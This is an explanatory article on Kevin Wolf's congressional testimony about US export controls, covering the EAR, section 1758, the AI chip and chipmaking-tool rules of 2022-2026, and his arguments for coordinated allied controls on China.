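# Kevin Wolf's testimony to Congress on export controls and AI chips

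## Kevin Wolf's career and how US export controls work

Kevin J. Wolf is an American lawyer who ran export-control policy and licensing at the US Commerce Department from 2010 to January 2017. Since leaving office, he has testified at least eleven times to congressional committees and the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to study the security implications of trade with China. He specializes in export controls, the rules that determine what may be sent abroad from the United States, to whom and for what use. For most of his career, few policy thinkers took an interest in these rules, but more did as Washington began using them to keep advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China.

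Most of these rules come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department bureau that writes and enforces controls on dual-use items and licenses their export. Dual-use items are commodities, software and technology with both civil and military uses. In his 2018 statement in *Modernizing Export Controls*, Wolf gives as one example a machine tool that can make a part for a commercial aircraft or the skin of a missile. The BIS rulebook is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The State Department has a separate rulebook for arms, which are listed on the US Munitions List. Under either system, a control usually means that the exporter must apply for a licence. Officials from Commerce, Defense, State and Energy review the applications for dual-use items.

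### Private practice and government service

At his confirmation hearing, Wolf (2010) told senators that he had spent nearly 16 years at the law firm Bryan Cave, working almost exclusively on export controls, sanctions and anti-boycott rules, mostly for US companies and their foreign affiliates. He already believed that outdated controls burden the economy without adding security, and can reduce security if they push manufacturing into countries with weak export controls. This view recurs throughout his later testimony.

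As Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, Wolf was responsible for the policy and administration of the dual-use system. He also represented Commerce on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the interagency body that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. His largest project was Export Control Reform. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Kevin Wolf Bio* (2024) calls him one of the reform's "primary architects". President Obama announced a review of the whole export control system in August 2009, and Defense Secretary Robert Gates outlined a reform in April 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the President's Reform Initiative* (2014).

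The reformers complained that the arms list covered trivial parts along with weapons. At a 2013 hearing, James Hursch, who directed the Defense Department's technology-security agency, gave the example of an ally waiting for a licence to receive a hose or a switch (U.S. House of Representatives, 2013). Under the "see-through" principle in the State Department's rules, an American part stayed under US jurisdiction even after a foreign company had built it into a larger product. A European manufacturer that fitted one listed American switch to a helicopter therefore had to consider whether it needed US permission each time it sold the helicopter abroad. Some manufacturers responded by designing their products without American parts.

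Wolf and his colleagues went through the arms list category by category. Items that helped preserve a US military advantage stayed with State, and the rest generally moved to Commerce's list, where BIS still controlled them under looser terms. In his 2016 testimony in *Export Control Reform*, Wolf put the number of items moved at hundreds of thousands, mostly parts and components. Exporters of those items no longer had to register, pay licence fees or get permission to market them abroad. They could also use licence exceptions, which allow a shipment without an application if the parties meet set conditions. One exception covered 36 friendly countries. The US kept its policy of refusing these military parts to China.

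Members of both parties objected at the 2013 hearing. Edward Royce, the committee's Republican chairman, worried that arms brokers would exploit the looser checks. Wolf answered that foreign parties using the exception for the 36 countries must already have gone through US licensing, and that only those countries' governments could be the final users. When Royce asked how much exporters would gain in dollars, Wolf had no estimate. Brad Sherman, a Democrat, asked whether anyone had studied if moving an item would lead companies to export blueprints and tooling, and so jobs, instead of goods. A State Department witness in effect said no, replying that each decision had been based on military advantage.

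There is a strong case that the reform cut paperwork, since this follows from the differences between the two rulebooks. The claim that it improved security rests more on argument than on evidence. Wolf argued that allied forces would work together more easily, foreign manufacturers would have less reason to avoid American parts, the rules would be more predictable, and officials could spend their time on risky shipments instead of allied orders they never refused.

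The reform did not create a single licensing agency or fully review the dual-use list, and both omissions mattered later. Its designers had wanted one agency, along with a single control list, a single computer system and a single body to coordinate enforcement. The agency needed legislation, which never came; "That was not to be," Wolf told the House in 2018. In the same statement, he conceded that the team had given extra effort to military items and only "traditional efforts" to new commercial technologies. The team had wanted to review the dual-use list from top to bottom too, but lacked the resources. In 2012 it did create a quick way to control an unlisted technology before allies agreed to do the same, on condition that the United States later proposed the control to them. The big disputes over chips have been about commercial technology, the part of the list that the reform had not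 rebuilt.

### Testimony since 2017 and professional interests

After leaving office, Wolf became a partner at the law firm Akin Gump, now called Akin. He has also been a non-resident fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Akin's biography page, *Kevin J. Wolf*, also lists him as a "Special Compliance Officer" for the State Department, monitoring whether one multinational company is following the arms-export rules and its settlement with the department, known as a consent agreement. The company appears to be the defence contractor L3Harris, since a link in Wolf's 2024 testimony leads to the department's $13 million settlement with it.

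Wolf testified often while in government, on subjects including drone exports (Wolf, 2010), the diversion of goods through third countries (Wolf, 2010, in *Transshipment and Diversion*) and controls on cyber tools (Wolf, 2016). The table omits those appearances and lists only his confirmation hearing and his known appearances as a private citizen. Three of these were before the Commission rather than a committee of Congress.

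| Date | Body | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 21 January 2010 | Senate Banking Committee | Confirmation as Assistant Secretary |
| 14 September 2017 | Senate Banking Committee | Foreign-investment review |
| 14 December 2017 | House Financial Services subcommittee | Operation of foreign-investment review |
| 14 March 2018 | House Foreign Affairs Committee | Modernising export controls |
| 26 April 2018 | House Energy and Commerce subcommittee | Reform of foreign-investment review |
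| 25 April 2019 | **Commission** | China in space |
| 4 June 2019 | Senate Banking Committee | Controls on technology and investment, China |
| 8 September 2021 | **Commission** | Export controls and investment review |
| 28 February 2023 | Senate Banking Committee | Sanctions and export controls |
| 11 May 2023 | House Foreign Affairs subcommittee | Oversight of BIS |
| 23 May 2024 | **Commission** | Limiting the flow of key technologies to China |
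| 20 November 2025 | House Foreign Affairs subcommittee | Chipmaking tools and their components |

The last entry comes from the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Export Control Loopholes* (2025), which names Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations as the other witnesses. When BIS later gave chip designers from allied countries more time to apply for approved status, Wolf explained the effect in written answers to S&P Global (2026).

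His first appearances after leaving office were about foreign investment. Congress was considering a bill to widen the powers of CFIUS, out of concern that Chinese buyers were acquiring sensitive technology through deals. In his 2017 remarks in *Examining the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States*, Wolf mainly argued that CFIUS can act only when there is a transaction within its jurisdiction, whereas an export control applies to the technology itself, however it changes hands. He said officials who are worried about a technology should therefore use export controls.

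He developed the point the following spring in *Perspectives on Reform of the CFIUS Review Process* (Wolf, 2018). One camp wanted the government to look into nearly every investment, because nobody can list in advance technologies that do not yet exist. The other wanted officials to identify the dangerous technologies first and regulate those. Wolf called both camps reasonable, but his experience in office inclined him to the second because narrow controls do less unintended harm, even though they are harder to write and need constant updating. The bill discussed at the March 2018 hearing became the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which gives BIS its permanent authority over dual-use exports.

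Wolf regularly opens his testimony by stating that the views are his own and that he is not advocating for or against any change in the law on anyone else's behalf. He does, however, earn his living from export control work. According to his Akin biography, which names no clients, he advises US semiconductor and other high-technology companies on complying with the EAR, including in dealings with blacklisted foreign companies, and defends companies under investigation for violations.

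Wolf has used his legal work as evidence at least once. In 2024 he told the Commission that people in allied countries suspect Washington of using chip controls to favour particular American companies, and said his work as a lawyer for many US companies allowed him to confirm that the suspicion was "decidedly not true". This knowledge is relevant, but nobody outside the firm can check it. His advice also overlaps somewhat with his clients' likely interests. American chip and tool companies lose sales when the United States acts alone, and Wolf's most persistent recommendation is that allies should impose the same controls. The overlap does not make the recommendation wrong, and he had held the underlying view for years, but it is a reason to test his claims about economic harm against other evidence. Some of his other advice, notably larger enforcement budgets, is less obviously what an exporter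 would ask for. He defends larger budgets as a way to protect companies that obey the rules from competitors that break them.

### How the rules reach an AI chip

Suppose a company in California designs an AI chip, a factory in Taiwan makes it, and a distributor in Taiwan wants to ship it to a data centre in China. The chip never enters the United States. For BIS to require a licence, the EAR must apply to the chip, and some provision must require a licence for this particular chip, buyer or use.

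Extraterritorial controls deal with the first condition. Wolf (2024), in *Key Economic Strategies for Leveling the US-China Playing Field*, describes two ways in which the EAR can apply to a foreign-made product. Under one, the *de minimis* rule, the EAR ordinarily do not apply if controlled American content makes up less than 25 per cent of the product's value, though BIS can lower the threshold to zero for particular items. A $100,000 server assembled in Taiwan would normally be covered if it contained $30,000 of controlled American parts, but not if it contained $20,000. The rule is poorly suited to the chip alone, because the American contribution lies in the design, the software and the factory's machinery, hardly any of which is a component of the finished chip.

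The foreign direct product rule depends instead on how an item was made. It can extend US controls to a foreign-made item produced with certain US technology or software, or with equipment that itself derives from such technology or software. According to Wolf, every semiconductor in the world is made partly with such equipment. The rule still does not apply to every chip sale, because each version also specifies which products, destinations or buyers it covers. In August 2020 BIS wrote a broad version aimed at the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, which applied even to foreign-made goods that were otherwise uncontrolled. Wolf regards that change as the model for all the significant extraterritorial controls on China and Russia since. By May 2024 he counted ten foreign direct product rules.

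Once the EAR apply, there are several separate grounds on which the distributor might need a licence:

- **List-based controls** depend on what the item is. BIS describes controlled items on the Commerce Control List, for chips largely by technical performance. It put advanced AI chips under control for China in October 2022 and widened the range a year later. If the chip meets the description, the distributor needs a licence whoever the Chinese buyer is.
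- **End-use controls** depend on what the buyer will do with the item. A chip too weak for the list can still need a licence if it is going into a supercomputer in China or to a military use there.
- **End-user controls** depend on who the buyer is. The best known is the Entity List, a BIS list of foreign parties to which exports need a licence, generally including exports of goods that nobody would otherwise control. BIS can also write to a particular company and tell it that specific exports now need a licence, without changing the rules for anyone else.

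US-person controls apply to people, even when the EAR does not cover the item. If the chip contained no American technology and came from a factory with no American equipment, neither extraterritorial rule would cover it, but an American engineer could still need a licence to help a Chinese customer build a supercomputer with it. For years these controls covered only work that supported weapons of mass destruction. In October 2022 BIS extended them to support for advanced chip production in China. According to Wolf, they also restrict support for supercomputers and chipmaking equipment.

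The grounds overlap by design, since each covers cases that another would miss. A list of controlled items does not cover an ordinary chip going to a dangerous project. The Entity List does not cover a company that BIS has not yet identified, such as one founded last month. Wolf has called this tailoring the system's "virtue and its vice". It spares harmless trade, but officials must work out the threat in advance and exporters must follow lengthy rules.

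A licence requirement also differs from a ban, because the government can approve applications. The outlet Legis1 reported that officials at a House hearing in July 2026 confirmed for the first time that Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, had begun shipping to China. A control's effect therefore depends on how the government handles applications as well as on the wording of the rule.

The buyer's location has also complicated the controls. In October 2023 BIS required licences for advanced chips going to companies headquartered in China, or owned by such companies, wherever the chips were delivered. The issue remained in June 2026, when the Trump administration acted to block sales of controlled chips to Chinese companies outside the mainland. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, praised the decision in the committee's *Moolenaar* (2026) for closing a "loophole".

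Even then a Chinese company could rent computing time on chips in somebody else's data centre abroad, without buying a chip or bringing one into China. On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule aimed at this practice, which the law firm Wiley describes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that the rule closes off remote use of chips that Chinese companies may not buy. The rule also restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under US arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

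## What counts as a national security reason for a control

For most of the period since the Cold War, US export controls covered weapons and the goods used to make them, and had little to do with a Chinese company renting computing time for commercial work. Wolf calls these older controls "classical". In 2024 he defined them as controls on weapons of mass destruction, conventional arms, and dual-use items with some identifiable relationship to developing, making or using those weapons. One of his examples is a radiation-hardened chip that a missile needs in order to work.

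Wolf (2023), in *Advancing National Security and Foreign Policy Through Sanctions, Export Controls*, contrasted classical control lists with "strategic" controls. Classical lists are based on what an item can do and name no target country. A strategic control starts from a particular country and can cover anything in the supply chain, including ordinary commercial goods, that the country needs to build listed items or to acquire a worrying capability of its own.

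Strategic controls are the older of the two. Wolf told the senators that during the Cold War, the United States and its allies used export controls to contain the Soviet Union economically as well as militarily. The narrower approach took shape in the 1990s, as Wolf was beginning his career. His testimony since 2017 records how he came to think it insufficient for China.

### What Wolf asked of Congress in 2017 and 2018

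In the 2017 debate over CFIUS's powers, Wolf told the Senate Banking Committee that foreign-investment review and export controls complement each other. Investment review suits dangers that come from the deal itself, such as a foreign buyer acquiring a site beside a military base, Americans' personal data or part of the power grid. When the concern was a technology, he preferred an export control, which applies even without such a deal and forces officials to describe clearly what they want to protect.

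Wolf told the House in March 2018 that a government deciding what to control must "work backwards and identify the threats first", because most cutting-edge technology poses no threat, while some old and simple military technology does. He thought security should come first, and rejected the common idea that export controls should balance it against economic interests. But he wanted controls to be narrow, since excessive ones weaken the defence industry and so harm security. He also said that export controls were not tools for industrial policy.

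Wolf's experience suggested that working backwards would be difficult. While he was in office, officials studied 3D printing and driverless vehicles for possible controls but struggled to identify which parts of either technology warranted them. He therefore wanted the bill that became ECRA to set up a regular, well-funded search for new technologies, drawing on experts from outside the export control system. Officials would publish draft rules for comment except in an emergency, then seek matching controls abroad and keep the rules up to date. A sponsor explains in the hearing transcript from the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2018) that the bill would govern technology transfers to foreigners abroad and inside the United States, and that CFIUS would continue alongside it.

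### Section 1758 and its missing definitions

The resulting provision is section 1758 of ECRA. It requires a "regular, ongoing interagency process" to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that the multilateral lists do not already cover. The sole standard is that a technology be "essential to the national security of the United States". Before imposing a control, officials must take into account:

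- how far the technology has developed in foreign countries;
- how the control may affect its development in the United States;
- how effectively the control would limit its spread to other countries.

They must also publish the proposed control for public comment. Congress also wrote into law a link between export controls and CFIUS review. Once a technology falls under the section, foreign investors may have to notify CFIUS of a deal that gives them access to it, even if they are not buying control of the company.

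Congress did not define "emerging", "foundational" or "national security" in ECRA. Wolf (2021), in *U.S.-China Relations in 2021*, told the US-China Commission that Congress deliberately left "national security" undefined because threats change and the executive branch normally defines them. ECRA's general policy statement is more specific, listing purposes such as preventing the spread of weapons and preserving American military superiority. It also says that national security requires the United States to keep its lead in science and manufacturing. The statement uses this requirement as a reason for restraint, since officials must check that controls do not damage the lead, although the requirement alone might seem to permit economic controls.

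BIS made slow progress without definitions. In 2018 it published a list of subjects to review, including artificial intelligence, quantum computing and biotechnology. It did not ask the public about foundational technologies until August 2020, two years after the act passed, and Wolf said he did not know why. Still, by October 2020 the Trump administration had added more than 35 controls on emerging technologies through the multilateral process. In May 2022 BIS gave up trying to separate "emerging" from "foundational" and began calling both "Section 1758 technologies".

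### The 2021 call for a stated objective

Wolf told the Commission in September 2021 that nobody could judge whether BIS was moving too slowly until somebody said what the new controls were for. To control missiles, he said, experts can take one apart and list the components, software and know-how that went into it, but they cannot do the same with "artificial intelligence". He described AI as largely a worldwide collection of know-how that draws on widely available items.

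He listed seven aims that people had proposed for controls on China and that lay outside the classical system:

- competition between great powers;
- secure supply chains;
- countering "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of using civilian technology to strengthen the armed forces;
- stopping theft of intellectual property;
- technological leadership;
- promoting democracy over authoritarianism;
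- preventing human rights abuses that rely on commercial technology.

Each of these aims would lead to a different list of controlled goods. Wolf wanted a senior official to announce an "actionable definition" of national security that stated which aims export controls could serve and left the rest to other laws. His model was Defense Secretary Gates's 2010 speech, which officials working on Export Control Reform returned to for seven years whenever they were unsure of their direction. He acknowledged that if officials announced too early what they planned to control, companies might move that work out of the United States before the rule was in place.

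Wolf's view of economic considerations had also changed by his 2021 testimony. In 2018 he had told the House that controls were not for industrial policy. Now he said Washington needed to start factoring in "economic considerations of common interest", because China was subsidising key industries in order to dominate them. He did not endorse controls meant to help American companies, and in 2024 he said that a control imposed solely for that reason would always backfire. But his 2021 position makes the line between national security and industrial policy harder to draw than it was in 2018.

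In February 2023 Wolf warned senators about the slogan "economic security is national security". Some people use it to argue for more exports, because foreign sales pay for research. Others use it to argue for protecting domestic manufacturers, or for stopping companies from making quick sales to customers who will later become their rivals. His request had also changed slightly since 2021. He now said that a lawyerly definition of national security was impossible, and that officials should define the objectives of each set of controls.

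Witnesses continue to describe those objectives differently. In *AI and the American Dream*, David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the Senate Banking Committee that export controls were important for preserving America's "technological, economic, and national-security advantages" (Feith, 2026). In Wolf's view, by contrast, economic advantage may bear on security but cannot justify a control by itself.

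### The chip rules of 2020, 2022 and 2023

BIS had begun to move beyond classical controls before anyone stated the policy in general terms. Its August 2020 rule on Huawei restricted foreign-made items based on the buyer, so officials did not have to show that each item had a military use. In early 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States and its allies restricted sales of commercial semiconductors and aircraft parts to Russia because its arms industry depended on such goods.

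The general statement for China came in September 2022 from Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. The United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies. Sullivan said that for technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips it must now keep "as large of a lead as possible". The following month BIS published rules intended to stop or delay the development and production in China of four things:

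- **Advanced semiconductors**, comprising logic chips, which process data, and two types of memory, DRAM and NAND, in each case beyond a set level of manufacturing technology.
- **Chipmaking equipment**, the machines used to manufacture semiconductors.
- **Advanced computing chips** important for AI, such as graphics processing units (GPUs).
- **Supercomputers**.

In *Reviewing the Bureau of Industry and Security, Part I*, Wolf (2023) told a House subcommittee that the rules reached commercial items several stages earlier in the supply chain than usual. BIS justified the rules by citing weapons of mass destruction, military modernisation and human rights abuses, and said that China was making advanced chips for use in weapons systems. The rules were not meant to affect the production of older types of chip. But Wolf said the administration had gone beyond concern about particular weapons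 and determined that China's ability to develop and make these four things was in itself a national security threat.

Congress had discussed controls of this kind when it wrote section 1758, but BIS did not use that section. BIS explained that the need was urgent and that a section 1758 rule would have required a comment period. ECRA's broader powers allowed it to act without one. In 2024 Wolf called it ironic that BIS had avoided the section in its first major unilateral effort to control such technologies, but he did not condemn the choice. In 2023 he had told senators that the rules should quiet complaints about BIS's slowness for a while.

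The choice had a drawback by Wolf's own account of how rules should be made. In 2021 he had said that drafters of export rules must be humble, because mistakes are easy to make and companies know far more than the government about what foreign suppliers can offer. The comment period exists to collect that information. By acting outside section 1758, BIS also avoided having to weigh the section's three factors. Urgency may have justified this, since advance notice would have given Chinese buyers time to stock up, but BIS issued the most important strategic control without applying the test that Congress had written for such controls.

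BIS revised the rules in October 2023 after reviewing their effects for a year. It required licences for a much wider range of GPUs and other chips, and extended licensing to the Middle East and other places from which chips might be diverted to China. It also added Chinese GPU developers to the Entity List and imposed controls on the use of Chinese GPU designs. The four targets stayed the same. Wolf told the Commission in 2024 that, whether or not people liked the policy, its objectives had been relatively coherent since the autumn of 2022.

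But the administration's descriptions were not entirely consistent. In April 2023 Sullivan said the controls would remain narrowly focused on technology that could tilt the military balance. A government that wants the largest possible lead in chips will control more technology than a government that cares only about the military balance, because some advances in chipmaking will make little military difference.

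### From the weapon to the tool

Wolf often has to defend the policy at conferences abroad, where many people doubt that it has a security purpose. They tell him that GPUs are for games and data centres, that chipmaking machines "just make chips", and that neither has anything to do with weapons. Behind this lies the classical assumption that an item deserves a control only if something inherent in it makes it usable for a weapon. In 2024 Wolf set out the answer he gives them, moving his arm further to the left at each stage. It amounts to the following argument:

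1. China openly uses civilian technology to modernise its weapons, so a commercial sale can serve its armed forces.
2. Designers need supercomputers to modernise a missile, and the missile needs AI functions to react more quickly.
3. Both the supercomputers and the AI need advanced chips.
4. Making those chips takes specialised machines, which themselves depend on specialised components.
5. The machines need skilled people to keep them running, including Americans.
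6. Restricting the computers, chips, machines, components and servicing therefore hinders the modernisation of the missile.

Wolf accepts that this idea of national security is broader than the classical one, but insists that security is still the motive. He justifies going beyond classical controls by pointing to China's policy of putting civilian goods to military use, and to how "force-multiplying" these technologies are, meaning that progress in them improves many weapons at once. He reports that most listeners say they understand American motives better after hearing this explanation.

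The argument is a good answer to the claim that civilian goods can have no security significance, but it helps less in deciding how far back in the supply chain controls should go, a question Wolf himself had put to the Senate in 2023. Each step shows that one thing is needed for another, but not how much a restriction would affect the weapon. A chip factory also needs concrete and electricity, yet nobody proposes to control those. The obvious reason is that China has plenty of both, not that they are too far removed from a missile.

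GPUs are the easier of two hard cases. The most powerful ones are used directly in AI systems and supercomputers, so they enter the argument at its third step. The objection that GPUs are for games is true of many models, and it affects where BIS should set the performance threshold. Wolf treats the threshold as a separate question from whether the controls have a security motive. He wants industry and government to keep correcting rules that cover too much or too little.

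Memory chips are harder to connect to weapons. People ask Wolf what "128 layer NAND" has to do with a nuclear weapon. NAND is the flash memory that stores data in phones and data centres, and manufacturers increase its capacity by stacking more layers. A supercomputer needs storage, so there is a connection, but memory has no particular role in Wolf's missile example. The case for controlling it depends more on the administration's other premise, that an advanced Chinese chip industry is a threat in itself. Someone who accepts the missile argument could still reject that premise, or accept it only for chips that a military would struggle to replace.

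Wolf also suggests a way to limit the chain. He says officials should start with each weapon or intelligence system that exists or could reasonably be created, and ask which technologies, from whatever source, would be "material to creating or ending" an advantage. They should also consider whether China can get the item elsewhere, which is close to what section 1758 requires. He notes that the United States and its allies hold few chokepoints in batteries or biotechnology, so similar controls there would have less effect even if the security concern were just as serious.

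Officials can apply this test, but outsiders can do little to check the result. Wolf told the Commission that few or none of the people in the room knew the answers for each technology. He expected specialists in the Defense and Energy departments to do the detailed analysis, some of which he expected to be classified.

### From chips to computing time

The BIS rule of 16 November 2026 restricts remote access to chips, which extends the controls from the chip to its use. The argument for controlling a tool because it helps people design weapons supports this step fairly directly. If the danger is what weapons designers can calculate, it matters little who owns the chip or which country it is in.

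A control on rented computing also differs greatly from a classical control, because a customer can use the same machines to model a missile one day and forecast retail sales the next. Like the Huawei rule, the new rule therefore depends mainly on who the customer is. It took effect in a year when Washington was also letting Nvidia ship its H200 chip to China, so the government was not treating all advanced computing power in Chinese hands as an unacceptable threat.

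## Why Wolf says controls need allies

Even a control with a sound security reason achieves little if the buyer can get the same item from another country. Much of Wolf's testimony is therefore about who imposes a control. Wolf (2024), in *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, uses three terms:

- **Unilateral controls** are those that only the United States imposes.
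- **Multilateral controls** come from a consensus decision in one of the four established regimes, in which governments agree on common lists of goods related to nuclear, chemical and biological, missile or conventional weapons.
- **Plurilateral controls** are those that like-minded countries impose with some coordination, outside the regimes or alongside them.

The multilateral regimes are a poor route to strategic controls on China. Russia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and related dual-use goods, and since 2021 it and other members have blocked additions to the control list. The Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological weapons, includes neither Russia nor China and has kept adding items such as peptide synthesizers. But its mandate is limited to weapons, so it cannot list DNA sequencers that a government uses to abuse human rights. The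 remaining option is plurilateral controls, which Wolf has recommended for years.

### Two tests for a control

Wolf told the House subcommittee in May 2023 that he judges controls by two tests. A control is "effective" if it stops or hinders the targeted users from getting the item from any source. If an American company stops selling a machine and a Japanese company supplies an equivalent, the control has failed, even if every American exporter obeys it. A control is "counterproductive" if foreign competitors earn the money American companies must forgo and use it to out-innovate or replace them. Wolf did not apply the second test to human rights controls or to controls on goods designed for military use, which he thought should meet different standards.

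His case against relying on unilateral controls has four steps:

1. When Washington stops American companies from selling a product, foreign companies can sell substitutes that contain no American technology. This is known as backfilling.
2. The *de minimis* and foreign direct product rules cover many foreign products, but manufacturers can eventually remove the American content and stop using American software and tools. Uncertainty about future rules gives them a reason to drop even harmless American parts.
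3. The extra sales pay for foreign research, and American industry loses the lead that made the control work.
4. If all the producer countries impose the control, it applies whatever the product contains, and companies gain nothing by designing out American parts.

Wolf accepts that unilateral controls are almost always effective at first in sectors that American companies dominate. He says they lose effectiveness at different rates depending on the technology, and cites section 4811(6) of ECRA. The act also requires controls under section 1758 to become multilateral within three years unless there is a good reason to keep them unilateral. Wolf concludes that officials who impose such a control in a hurry should expect that allies will probably follow soon. BIS issued the October 2022 chip rules under other powers, so the three-year limit did not apply to them.

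Wolf is persuasive about the direction of change but says little about its speed. He told the Commission that he was reporting "anecdotes and impressions" on effectiveness and had little data on job losses that he could share. He suggested the Commission collect the figures from companies in confidence. Speed matters a great deal because the chip controls aim to delay China as well as to stop it. A unilateral control might be worth imposing if it worked for ten years, but probably not if it worked for only two.

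Wolf rejects the complaint that calling for allied controls is an excuse for not acting, and he allows several exceptions to the need for allies. He thinks the United States should restrict instruments of torture and mass-surveillance equipment on principle, even if other countries keep selling them. He also thinks it should act alone to prevent harm to soldiers or others, or where it has a unique advantage in a technology that matters to national security. That last exception could cover a lot, since supporters of the October 2022 rules could have invoked it for the AI chips and chipmaking tools in which American companies led.

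### Chipmaking tools after 2023

Chipmaking tools show what happens when allies match only part of a control. Five companies hold 80 to 85 per cent of the world market: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on silicon wafers. In 2019 the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to keep these machines out of China. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type, can make both ordinary and fairly advanced chips.

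In the summer of 2023, Japan and the Netherlands separately imposed controls on specific equipment for making advanced logic chips. BIS revised its list that October so that the three countries' lists mostly matched. Wolf called the allied measures the first plurilateral controls not specific to Russia, and expected them to be "quite effective" at delaying Chinese production of advanced chips.

But by May 2024 no other country had copied three further parts of the American policy:

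- **End-use controls** on unlisted goods that support the production of advanced chips, chipmaking tools or supercomputers in China.
- **End-user controls** on sales to companies on the Entity List.
- **Servicing controls** on the help that a country's own citizens and companies give to such projects.

Suppose an advanced chip factory in China is on the Entity List and wants an ordinary cleaning machine that is on no control list. An American company needs a licence to sell the machine, and its engineers need one to maintain the factory's equipment. A Japanese competitor could do both freely unless an American extraterritorial rule applied. Wolf thought these unmatched controls were "quickly becoming ineffective". Allies have not matched them partly because most of their export laws date from the period of classical controls and give governments less power than ECRA gives BIS over unlisted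 goods, named companies or their citizens' work abroad.

The gap had narrowed only a little by November 2025, when McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, compared the two sets of controls:

| Activity | United States | Netherlands and Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Selling listed advanced tools anywhere in China | Blocked | Blocked, under similar lists |
| Selling other tools to advanced Chinese factories | Blocked, including basic tools | Blocked for certain advanced tools only |
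| Servicing equipment at those factories | Restricted; American companies have stopped | Largely unrestricted |
| Selling components to Chinese toolmakers | Blocked for most major toolmakers | Unrestricted, unless specially designed for a listed tool |

Even where the lists match, they leave out some DUV machines that only Dutch and Japanese companies make. McGuire says China could not produce advanced chips without those machines, and probably could not keep them running without ASML's engineers.

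### The Russia coalition and Wolf's proposals

Wolf cites the coalition that restricted exports to Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine as an example of a better arrangement. It had 38 members, including Taiwan, and in 2023 he called it "effectively a fifth export control regime". Each government controlled its own companies' goods, so the restrictions also covered products made without American technology. The main remaining problem was enforcement, especially against middlemen in other countries.

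The invasion gave those governments a shared reason to act, but Wolf has found no such shared reason when he speaks abroad about China. He reports one view as "North Korea is a threat. China is a market." Some listeners accept the American reasoning but keep quiet because their own companies gain when American ones withdraw. Others say no ally will adopt such broad controls on so large a market.

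Another group says that Washington's openness about its aims has made China develop the same technologies faster. Allied agreement would not answer this objection, since tighter controls give China more reason to make its own tools. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report on tool sales by the House Select Committee on the CCP, offers a partial answer. In 2015, long before the broad American and allied controls, China set targets for making its own DUV and EUV machines, but it had still not produced a commercially viable version of either.

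By McGuire's account, the United States built the Russia coalition by applying its extraterritorial controls to foreign products and exempting countries that adopted equivalent rules. If so, the coalition is also a precedent for pressuring allies. This is compatible with Wolf's reading, since governments already alarmed by the invasion may have needed only modest pressure. Getting them to adopt similar controls on China would take more.

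Wolf's proposals rely mainly on persuasion. In 2023 and 2024 he urged Congress to support a new regime that could control strategic goods, items used in human rights abuses, and weapons-related goods that Russia's veto keeps off the existing lists. The regime would also cover end uses and end users. In 2024 he welcomed a looser substitute, when Britain, France, Spain and Japan each imposed national controls on items such as quantum computers and chipmaking equipment. Officials informally called this "Wassenaar Minus One".

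He also wanted the United States and its allies to publish standards for the legal powers and resources that export control agencies need, and then help allied legislatures provide them. A special envoy would work on this full time, going from country to country to explain the security case and hear each government's concerns. Wolf expected allied defence ministries to be useful in this effort, because in many countries trade officials handle export controls without involving those ministries.

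Finally, he listed sixteen ways to reward countries that join, since they are more exposed than the United States to Chinese retaliation. One was to relax American controls on trade with them, as Washington had done for Australia and Britain under the AUKUS defence partnership. Another was to give countries such as South Korea and the Netherlands priority for G7 membership. Wolf said most were "probably bad ideas for other reasons" and that he wanted to start a discussion.

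One item on the list is closer to a penalty. The United States could keep requiring licences to send newly controlled goods to an ally until that ally adopted the same control. Wolf therefore does not rule out pressure, but he told the Commission that leverage and "arm-twisting" alone could not produce the controls, because allies must believe that the controls serve their own security.

### The November 2025 hearing

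The House subcommittee discussed the gap in tool controls on 20 November 2025. Its chairman, Bill Huizenga, said America "must close these loopholes" to stop China from using American technology to modernise its military (Medill on the Hill, *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking*, 2025). Sydney Kamlager-Dove, the senior Democrat, said the Trump administration's export control policy was falling short in several areas (Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, *Ranking Member Kamlager-Dove Delivers Opening Remarks at South and Central Asia Subcommittee*, 2025).

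Wolf reportedly wanted a precise definition of "loophole". The source for this, Citizen Portal's *Experts tell House panel export-control gaps let China build chipmaking capacity* (2025), is weak because it is a machine-written summary that warns of possible errors. But the request fits what he told the Commission in 2024, that policymakers who dislike what the rules allow should change the rules rather than criticise exporters for complying with them.

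A definition would have helped, because the gaps in McGuire's statement are of several kinds:

- **A drafting gap.** Foreign subsidiaries of American toolmakers could sell certain equipment to listed Chinese factories when their parent companies could not. BIS acted against this in December 2024.
- **Evasion.** A listed Chinese chipmaker can buy tools through an affiliate that BIS has not listed, sometimes located across the street from a listed factory.
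- **A difference between governments.** Dutch and Japanese companies can lawfully make sales that American companies cannot.
- **A deliberate limit.** The October 2022 rules were not meant to restrict the production of older types of chip.

BIS can fix the first by rewriting a rule and reduce the second by listing more companies and investigating more sales. Closing the difference between governments requires diplomacy or compulsion. Removing the deliberate limit would change the policy's purpose.

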